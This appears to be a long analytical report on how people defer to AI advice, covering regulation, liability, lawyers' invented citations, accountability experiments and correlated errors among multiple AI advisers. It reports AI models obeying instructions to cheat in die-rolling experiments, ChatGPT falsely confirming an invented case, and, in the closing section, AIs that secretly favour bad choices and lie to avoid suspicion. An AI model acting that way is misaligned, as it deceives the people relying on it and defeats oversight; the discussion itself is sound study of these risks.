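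These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them that July. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

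Even when the rules apply, an organisation could comply and still lack the records an auditor needs to work out how often staff follow the AI's advice. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It does not generally require a record of what staff did with the advice, although for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera, the log must identify the people who verified the result.

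Six months can also be too short to compare advice with outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each score with a patient's health over a year, which would have been impossible if the hospital had deleted the scores after six months. A bank may wait several years to find out whether a borrower repays. Organisations can keep records for longer than the Act's minimum, but storage costs money, and privacy law gives them a reason to delete personal data they no longer need.

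The Act also exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they do not materially influence a decision, for example because they only do preparatory work for a person's assessment. A supplier might claim this exemption for an advisory system on the grounds that a person always decides. That claim is wrong where people follow 80% of wrong advice, but a regulator would need evidence of how often people follow the advice to show this, and the supplier of an exempt system does not have to keep the logs that would provide that evidence.

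### Who reads the record

A record of advice will do no more good than the warning emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored if nobody has the job of reading it. At half an hour each, 150 checks a month take 75 hours, or roughly half of one person's working time. That is little work for an organisation that makes 10,000 decisions a month, but the checks are easy to cut, because when nobody checks, there appear to be no errors.

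An auditor inside the organisation can see everything but, like Sandra Palmen at the Dutch tax authorities, may have trouble getting managers to listen, especially those who chose the AI. The supplier is better placed to notice a pattern because it can combine records from many customers. The maker of the American health software could check 3.7 million patients, and it readily confirmed the fault when asked, but only after outsiders had found it. A supplier also has a commercial reason not to look for faults.

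Outside researchers don't have that conflict of interest, but they rarely get access. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so researchers usually have to guess at the causes of a fault from its effects. Obermeyer's team had exceptional access to the software's inputs, predictions and results. Privacy also limits what outside researchers can share. The team could not publish the patients' data, so they released their code with an artificial dataset that imitated it. Others can use this to check the method, but not to look for new faults in the real records.

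Regulators can demand logs from a supplier under the AI Act, though they need some reason to ask for a particular log. The people harmed can often provide that reason. A refused applicant knows that something went wrong in one case, but can't tell whether it happened to anyone else. An auditor with the whole record could find out in an afternoon. An organisation could therefore start an audit whenever it receives a few similar complaints, in addition to its random checks.

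Another AI could read all 10,000 cases every month, which no human auditor could do. It would catch slips such as a misplaced decimal point and could pick out unusual cases for people to examine. But if it has the same blind spots as the adviser, it will approve the same wrong advice, and this second approval will make an error seem even less likely.

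## A person who answers in law

A record of advice also identifies the people who acted on it, and a court or regulator can hold them or their employers responsible. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI. Holding people responsible might make an advice-only deployment safer in three ways. People who expect to answer for their mistakes may take more care before they act. If they do harm anyway, the victim can claim compensation from somebody. And a person can refuse to carry out advice that is plainly unlawful.

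Deference to AI advice weakens some of these effects of legal responsibility more than others. Taking more care means rejecting more of the wrong advice, so people who defer completely take no extra care, whatever the legal penalty. Victims can still claim compensation, however little thought the person gave to the act. Refusal depends on people who follow ordinary advice but would still reject advice to commit a crime.

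### Whether accountability makes people check

In the 1990s, researchers began using flight simulations to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study that provides a baseline. An automated aid told 40 students when to press certain buttons. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. On six occasions the aid's instruction contradicted the instruments, and the students obeyed it 3.92 times on average, or about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed it all six times.

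In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task and told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance. Others had to justify only the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they kept the aircraft on target, and a comparison group did not have to justify anything. Students accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions and missed fewer problems that it had failed to report. Accountability for speed or tracking did not give the same protection. An insurance company that questions its claims handlers about slow work, but never about wrong refusals, is therefore unlikely to make them more careful.

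The results were less clear for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots are already accountable for their passengers' lives at work, so the instruction may not have added much. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

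Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (July 2026) tested a more concrete threat, the loss of money, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly.

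| Experiment | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder before every question | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had the AI were more accurate when money was at stake, partly because they asked for its advice less often. But people without the AI still did much better. The incentive narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a tenth to a third, from 18 percentage points to 16 in the first experiment, from 17 to 11 in the next, and from 20 to 13 in the last. It also did little to make people admit ignorance. With a reminder before every question, people with money at stake declined to answer 41% of the time when they had no AI and 8% of the time when they could consult it.

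The ten-cent penalty was trivial but certain, whereas a professional who follows wrong advice will probably never face a lawsuit, even though one can end a career. Shaw and Nave's paid participants, who also learned at once whether they were right, still followed most of the wrong advice. The experiments suggest that making people answer for their accuracy makes them somewhat more careful, but not enough for anyone to rely on accountability.

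### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Court filings test, outside the laboratory, whether legal responsibility makes people check an AI's output, and it should work here if it works anywhere. A lawyer who signs a filing answers for its contents, and a judge can fine the lawyer or refer them for professional discipline. Checking that a cited case exists takes a minute or two, and the opposing lawyer has good reason to look for mistakes.

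The first famous failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the claimant, used ChatGPT for research and filed a document that cited decisions the chatbot had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had said yes. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

Lawyers around the world read about this, but the number of cases kept growing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. In May 2025 it listed 10 rulings from 2023 and 37 from 2024. The total had passed 700 by December 2025 and passed 1,000 the following spring.

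Penalties have grown too, though most remain small compared with a law firm's income. A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025. Earlier that year, in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a retired judge overseeing part of the case ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 towards their opponent's costs. Some of the authorities they cited had persuaded him, but when he looked them up he found that they did not exist. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from their case. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not working as deterrents, because there were already so many similar cases.

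That inference is too quick, because the number of cases also depends on how many people use AI. In the American Bar Association's surveys, the share of lawyers who reported using it nearly tripled, from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. The rulings in Charlotin's database rose 3.7-fold between the same years, so wider use could explain most of that growth. It can't explain most of the growth in 2025, when rulings rose more than tenfold, because the share of lawyers using AI could at most have roughly tripled again. But many of the people in the database were representing themselves and had no licence to lose. Lawyers who already used AI may also have used it for more of their work, and judges and opponents had learned to look for invented citations.

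Measuring how well sanctions deter mistakes would require a count of all filings written with AI, including the accurate ones, and courts don't keep one. If the error rate per filing fell while the number of filings rose sharply, sanctions may have prevented many mistakes. The cases do show that lawyers still defer to AI a good deal, even when they are answerable for errors and checking takes little effort. In October 2025 a New York judge, Joel Cohen, sanctioned a lawyer who, after being caught with invented citations, included more of them in a written reply to the request for sanctions.

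### When following the advice is legally safer

Legal responsibility can also make people defer more to AI. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to explain to a jury why they ignored a warning, while a doctor who followed its mistaken advice can cite that advice in their defense.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had injured a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard treatment reduced their risk of liability, but those who rejected advice to give unusual treatment, and gave standard treatment instead, got no comparable protection.

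In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer and decide whether the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. For the brain bleed, about 56% said the radiologist had failed in that duty when no AI was used. The share was about 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough to be chance, and about 73% when the AI had found it. The results for lung cancer were similar, at about 65%, 64% and 79% in the same order.

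These figures imply a bias towards deferring to the AI. Suppose that the brain-bleed percentages applied to every kind of mistake, and that a radiologist wanted only to avoid losing in court. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, a radiologist who follows it loses in court with probability 0.50*p*, and one who overrules it loses with probability 0.73(1 − *p*). Overruling is then legally safer only if *p* is above about 59%. If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, overruling is better for the patient whenever *p* is above 50%. For a radiologist who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong, overruling it would then be better for the patient, but following it would be legally safer.

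The bias is probably greater when an AI reports an abnormality. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, which rarely leads to a lawsuit, but the patient may die if the radiologist dismisses a real abnormality.

Telling participants acting as jurors how often the AI was wrong helped radiologists who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed, learning that half of its alarms were false reduced the share who sided with the patient from 73% to about 49%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, learning that it rarely missed one reduced the share from 50% to about 34%. With or without this information, participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had agreed with the AI.

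Real juries hear experts and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers settle them according to what they expect a jury to do. The law might also come to favour deference more directly, because courts usually judge a doctor by what competent colleagues would have done. Once most of those colleagues follow the AI, following it becomes evidence of proper care. A doctor who has good reasons to disagree can reduce the legal risk by writing them down at the time, but that takes more effort than agreeing with the AI.

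### Refusing to do what the AI recommends

A person who defers to an AI's advice on ordinary matters may still refuse to forge a signature. Köbis and colleagues studied such refusals in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying.

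About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they could hand the task to a machine and tell it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, about 85% were dishonest, without having to type a false number or ask the machine to do so. This counts in favour of advice-only deployment, because a person who receives advice still has to commit the dishonest act.

In other experiments, people wrote instructions for either a human or an AI to carry out. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty, human agents obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed roughly 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and task. The models refused more often when given explicit prohibitions, especially ones that named the forbidden act. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

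The difference grows if a plan needs several people. If three people must each do something dishonest, and each independently agrees 40% of the time, all three will agree about 6% of the time. Three machines that each obey 95% of the time will all obey about 86% of the time. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so the human figure would be higher.

But the human agents in these experiments knew that somebody was asking them to cheat. An AI adviser can offer a reason for the act, and may be the only source of the facts that would make it look wrong. Leib, Köbis and others tested AI advice with a similar die-rolling game in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024). People lied more after reading advice that encouraged dishonesty, whether a person or an AI had written it and whether or not they knew which. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest.

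Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime can't rely on superior orders as a defence if the order was manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but a recommendation to strike a building that an outdated file lists as a barracks is not, and an officer who trusts the file has no reason to refuse. Refusal therefore protects people mainly against advice that looks criminal to anyone who reads it. Few of the 200 errors in the running example would look criminal.

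### When somebody decides in name only

Many legal protections apply only when a machine decides alone. A company could try to avoid them by having a clerk approve each output, so courts and legislators have had to decide how much the clerk must contribute.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are based solely on automated processing (Article 22). SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused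 almost all consumer loan applications from people with poor scores. The Court also noted that applicants would lose protection under SCHUFA's interpretation, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to, since it had made no decision.

The ruling treats an adviser as the decider when people follow its advice often enough, though the Court gave no figure. It also means the supplier of the advice cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the recipient.

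The United Kingdom has replaced its own version of Article 22. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. For significant decisions of this kind, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Under the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Tameside*, officials in England must also take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer the question before them. An official who approves an AI's recommendation without opening the file may breach that duty, and a court can then cancel the decision. But courts give officials considerable latitude over how far to inquire, and most people who receive a wrong decision never go to court.

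Colorado has gone further than either. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, even if only by ranking or recommending. After an unfavourable decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review" where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence and have authority to override the decision. The bill is one of the few legal texts to address deference directly, because its definition of meaningful review excludes a reviewer who defaults to the system's output.

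The state then had to decide how anyone could prove influence. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on the question in August, and the state's Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. If an AI gives a job applicant a score and the employer looks at it before or during the decision, the rules presume that the score influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. An employer could probably do this if the manager had interviewed the candidates and read their work, but could not if the manager had simply hired the top name on the list.

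This reverses the usual assumption that a human decider is in control until somebody shows otherwise. The reversed assumption is more realistic, given how often people followed the AI's advice in the experiments. An employer can point to decisions that differed from the AI's output, but that evidence may be misleading, because a manager could produce such decisions by rejecting a few recommendations at random. Planted errors would be better evidence, because they would show how often the manager rejects wrong advice.

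Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, urged the state in October to narrow the presumption to match the statute. He also complained that the Attorney General's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" gave companies nothing definite to plan around. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has paused enforcement while it considers a challenge by the AI company xAI, and the rules were not yet final in early December, according to Staney. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and must usually give companies 60 days to correct a violation first.

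California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, cover fewer advisory systems. They apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business whose staff meet these conditions is exempt. This gives businesses a reason to provide real review, but also to overstate how thorough their existing review is.

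### Who pays when an AI acts alone

Somebody is usually liable for what an acting AI does, which limits the advantage of advice-only deployment in compensating people who are harmed. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care, that the AI did not cause the harm, or that somebody else shares the fault.

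These remaining defences can leave a victim worse off when a person acts on an AI's advice than when the AI acts alone. If an AI pays out a pension to the wrong account by itself, the victim can sue the company that ran it and perhaps the company that built it. If a clerk made the payment on the AI's advice, the developer can also argue that the clerk should have checked. Colorado's law lets courts divide fault in discrimination cases between the developer and the organisation using the system. It also bars the two from using a contract to shift the cost of their own discrimination to each other, and provides that using AI excuses nobody from existing duties.

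The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a hospital patient could claim in full even if a nurse had carelessly followed the AI's advice. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it would not help someone who lost only a job or a benefit payment.

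It is less clear how far the directive covers bad advice. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the older directive, the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper whose health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. She had a painful reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI that calculates a dose from a patient's data is much more like a machine than a newspaper column is, and courts may well treat it as one. Still, a manufacturer could plausibly make the newspaper's argument about a chatbot that only gives advice, but not about a pump that injects the drug.

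Some advice-only deployments have no professional who answers in law for acting on the AI's advice. When a patient asks a chatbot about a rash and follows its advice at home, the patient is both the person who acts and the person harmed if the advice is wrong. The patient can then blame only the company behind the chatbot, as they would if an AI had acted on its own.

### Blame without control

A person in the middle may end up answering for decisions they had no real power to change. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person protects the reputation of the technology and its owners by taking the blame.

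The best-known example involves an AI that acted rather than advised. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the car to take over if necessary, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given her the tedious task of supervising a machine that seldom needed intervention, and accident investigators criticised the company for poor safety management.

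Advisory systems can create the same problem less visibly. If an employer expects 250 decisions in an eight-hour day, a clerk has under two minutes for each. Punishing the clerk for a wrong decision may be unfair, and it will not give the clerk more time to check the next one. The clerk may also not feel responsible. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers weaken users' sense of moral agency.

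The objection is strong against making individual staff answerable, but much weaker against making their employer so. The employer chooses the AI, sets the pace and decides whether anyone audits the results. In the running example, checking ten cases a day prevented 116 wrong decisions a month, or $1.16 million of harm. At half an hour each, the checks take about 100 hours a month, which costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. An employer that had to compensate victims for even 1% of that harm would save money by running the checks, even if its staff followed every recommendation.

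An employer that can blame a clerk has less reason to pay for checks. The clerk's presence could then make an AI that only advises more dangerous than one that acts on its own, whose owner would have nobody else to blame.

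## Consulting several independent advisers

An employer that has to pay for wrong decisions could also ask a second AI about each case. The benefit of a second recommendation may survive deference better than the other benefits, because nobody can follow two recommendations that contradict each other. If one AI advises a claims handler to pay and another advises them to refuse, even a handler who has never questioned an AI and sees nothing wrong with either recommendation has to choose, wait or refer the case to somebody else.

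A second adviser doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the first, because the handler then sees only agreement. It also doesn't help if the two advisers disagree and the handler settles the disagreement badly.

### What a second adviser could catch

Suppose that advice is either right or wrong, and that each of two advisers is wrong with probability *p*. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if knowing that one is wrong doesn't change the odds that the other is, and 1 if they always err together. The probability that both are wrong is

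*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

and the probability that they disagree is 2(1 − ρ)*p*(1 − *p*).

In the running example, *p* is 2%. If the errors are independent, both advisers are wrong in 4 of the 10,000 cases and disagree in 392. If ρ is 0.6, both are wrong in about 122 cases and disagree in about 157.

A second adviser reduces errors only if people resolve disagreements better than a coin toss would. Someone who tosses a coin whenever the advisers disagree will get half of those cases wrong. With independent advisers, that means 196 wrong acts, plus the 4 cases in which both advisers were wrong. The total of 200 is the same as if the person had followed one adviser without question, and it doesn't change with the correlation between the advisers' errors.

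Referring disagreements to a specialist is one way to do that. Suppose staff follow the advisers whenever they agree, and the specialist gets 90% of the disputed cases right (an invented figure). With independent advisers, wrong acts fall from 200 to about 43. With a correlation of 0.6, they fall only to about 137. At half an hour per case, the 392 referrals from independent advisers would take 196 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the specialist to examine every case.

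### How often AIs make the same mistake

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that the teams' errors would be independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions almost never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, far more than expected if their errors were independent, and eight failed together on two of the tests. Students working separately had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

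AI models have more in common than those students, since their developers train them on much of the same text. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the formula's ρ for up to 67 models. The average was about 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions and 0.53 on mathematics problems. On a mixture of general questions, it was only slightly lower for models from different developers (0.46) than for models from the same developer (0.53). In a separate comparison, ρ was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for different models of similar accuracy.

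The table applies some of these figures to the running example, with the same specialist settling disagreements.

| Second adviser | ρ | Both wrong | Disagreements | Wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 4 | 392 | 43 |
| Model from another developer | 0.46 | 94 | 212 | 115 |
| Another model from the same developer | 0.53 | 108 | 184 | 126 |
| Same model asked again | 0.80 | 161 | 78 | 169 |

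These estimates are rough, because Chen's models were wrong much more than 2% of the time and the correlation could differ for rarer errors. Still, a realistic second adviser seems to prevent somewhat under half of the errors, whereas an independent one would prevent nearly four-fifths.

The formula also treats all wrong answers as the same. Two AIs that both recommend a wrong dose may recommend different wrong doses, and a nurse would then see a disagreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs drawn from 71 models that had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This 60% is a different quantity from ρ. If it applied to the 122 shared errors in the example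 with a ρ of 0.6, about 49 of them would still appear as disagreements and 73 would stay hidden.

The rate can be much higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. A customer who bought both to get a second opinion would have learned almost nothing from it.

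A rejected job applicant who applies elsewhere is also looking for a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants presumably deserved their rejections, so error accounts for only part of the gap. Still, applying to more firms would not have helped the applicants without interviews much.

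### Whether better AIs are more alike

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for shared developers and designs, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found it with a different measure, called CAPA. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so CAPA compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

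CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If they give the same answer 90% of the time, CAPA is about 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA scores rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

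This trend makes a second adviser a weaker check, but people aren't necessarily worse off. Suppose better training cuts each adviser's error rate from 2% to 0.5% and raises the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.46 to 0.80. Each adviser then repeats 80% of the other's errors, up from 47%. But shared errors fall from 94 to 40 per 10,000 cases because each adviser makes fewer errors.

### Why ten advisers may be little better than two

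If two advisers are too alike, an organisation might try ten. For *n* advisers whose errors all have correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally precise:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

However many advisers people consult, their advice can never be worth more than that of 1/ρ independent advisers, where ρ is the correlation between the advisers' errors. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.67. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit of this kind for panels of AI judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of small models estimating unknown quantities, so thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used another method and found that 17 models that answer questions about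 images were worth fewer than three independent voters.

AI forecasters look just as similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The AI figure probably overstates the faults these models share, because good forecasters can also make the same errors. For example, if three of them all give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss. The comparison with people is also loose because the human range comes from other studies.

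Even the average correlation can make a large panel look safer than it is. Chen proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. In the running example, an error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.6 would arise if every AI got the same 121 or so of the 10,000 cases wrong and made rare, independent mistakes on the rest. A panel of any size would then agree on the wrong answer in those 121 cases. Chen found signs of this pattern in 67 models, which all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is more than twice as many shared failures as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

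The form of the question also mattered. At least one of Chen's models was right on every one of 79 science questions when they chose from listed answers, but all of them were wrong on ten of the same questions when they had to write their own. The second result is more relevant to ordinary use, because most requests for advice don't come with a list of options.

Majority voting can reduce accuracy when weak models outvote a strong one. In the study of Colombian law, the majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who saw all 15 answers would not have known which one to believe.

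### What people do with two opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. All of them received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and some also saw a second opinion. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another person. Participants who saw it followed less of the AI's wrong advice but also less of its right advice, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

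Their statistical model implies that a typical participant followed the AI's wrong advice about 79% of the time with no second opinion, and between 49% and 59% of the time when the second opinion contradicted it. Contradiction also reduced how often participants followed correct advice, from about 87% to between 67% and 73%. If the AI had been wrong in half of the disagreements, as it would be if the two advisers were equally accurate, participants would have sided with the correct adviser about 58% of the time.

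That is only slightly better than flipping a coin. In the running example, staff who chose this well would commit about 169 wrong acts instead of 200 if the advisers were independent, and about 183 if the advisers came from different developers. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a rule that sends disagreements to someone better able to settle them.

In a second experiment, with 516 people, researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI, although it again came from a person. The label made little difference overall. Participants followed wrong advice significantly less often in every group except the one whose supposed second AI mostly agreed with the first, which is the arrangement most similar to buying two popular chatbots.

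People may do better if they choose when to see a second opinion. In a third experiment, participants had to click a button to see one. Those who did so at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. However, people who defer to the AI may never click the button, so an organisation could not rely on this alone.

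Another approach is to make the AI argue both sides. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of sentences that an AI had written. The main results concern 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had little confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong. They no longer did worse when the same fact-checker instead gave them two cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

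On sentences the fact-checker had got right, people who saw the AI argue both sides did no better than people working alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that participants may have ignored the arguments. That would be understandable, because an AI told to argue both sides will do so even when there is nothing to disagree about. People did better when the fact-checker showed only its search results and quotations from its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences it had got right and did not fall on those it had got wrong.

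### When the advisers agree on a wrong answer

People can defer more to several advisers who agree than to a single adviser. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied 348 people who predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Participants gave an initial answer, saw predictions from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The table shows how often people with a correct first answer kept it when the advice was wrong.

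| Task | One AI, wrong | Three AIs, two wrong | Three AIs, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 56% | 65% | 32% |

People abandoned a correct answer much more often when three AIs opposed it than when one did. The agreement may not explain the whole gap, because cases that fooled all three models may have been unusually confusing for people too. But participants also became more confident after seeing unanimous advice, even though the models were trained on the same data, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed.

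On balance, three AIs still made people more accurate than one did on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating, because unanimous advice was usually right and a single dissent made people more willing to trust their own judgment. Five AIs improved accuracy no more than one did. When the five split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

False agreement between advisers can't raise the follow rate much among staff who already follow nearly all advice, but it may do more damage among the people who review their decisions. A manager or judge who would have questioned one AI's recommendation may let it pass when two AIs support it, and an auditor may skip those cases. An organisation that sends disagreements to a specialist should therefore also check a random sample of cases where its advisers agreed.

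### Choosing the adviser one likes

A person with several advisers can also keep asking until one gives the answer they want. Suppose a manager wants to approve a bad project, and each AI adviser has a 2% chance of wrongly endorsing it. If the manager needs only one endorsement, consulting five independent advisers instead of one raises the chance of getting it from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the five always erred together, the chance would stay at 2%. Independence therefore makes bad approvals more likely when one endorsement is enough, although it makes them less likely when the advisers must agree.

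The same thing can happen more slowly when people choose which AI to use. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies this choice by offering each participant three AI advisers built from that participant's own values. One matches the decision those values favour, another matches the reasons, and the third matches both. A commercial market could also drift towards advisers that match their customers' values, since customers can leave an adviser that keeps contradicting them. If a person keeps two advisers because both are agreeable, the two will seldom disagree with each other when it matters.

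An organisation can prevent some of this by deciding in advance which advisers it will consult and what it will do if they disagree. It should also record every answer, because a record containing only the favourable one looks as if the organisation asked a single adviser and got that answer.

### Whether the truth is where they would meet

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered advisers that mislead, a harder case than advisers that are only mistaken. They proposed consulting several AIs with different motives and preventing them from coordinating. Because there are many possible lies but only one truth, these AIs should converge on the truth.

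For example, a city asks two AIs which of 20 sites is best for a hospital, and each secretly favours a different bad site. If both lie, they name different sites and the city learns that something is wrong. An AI that wants to avoid suspicion can't know which lie the other will tell, so the true answer is its safest choice. The argument is much weaker for a yes-or-no question, because there is only one false answer and two AIs that lie will both give it, even without coordinating.

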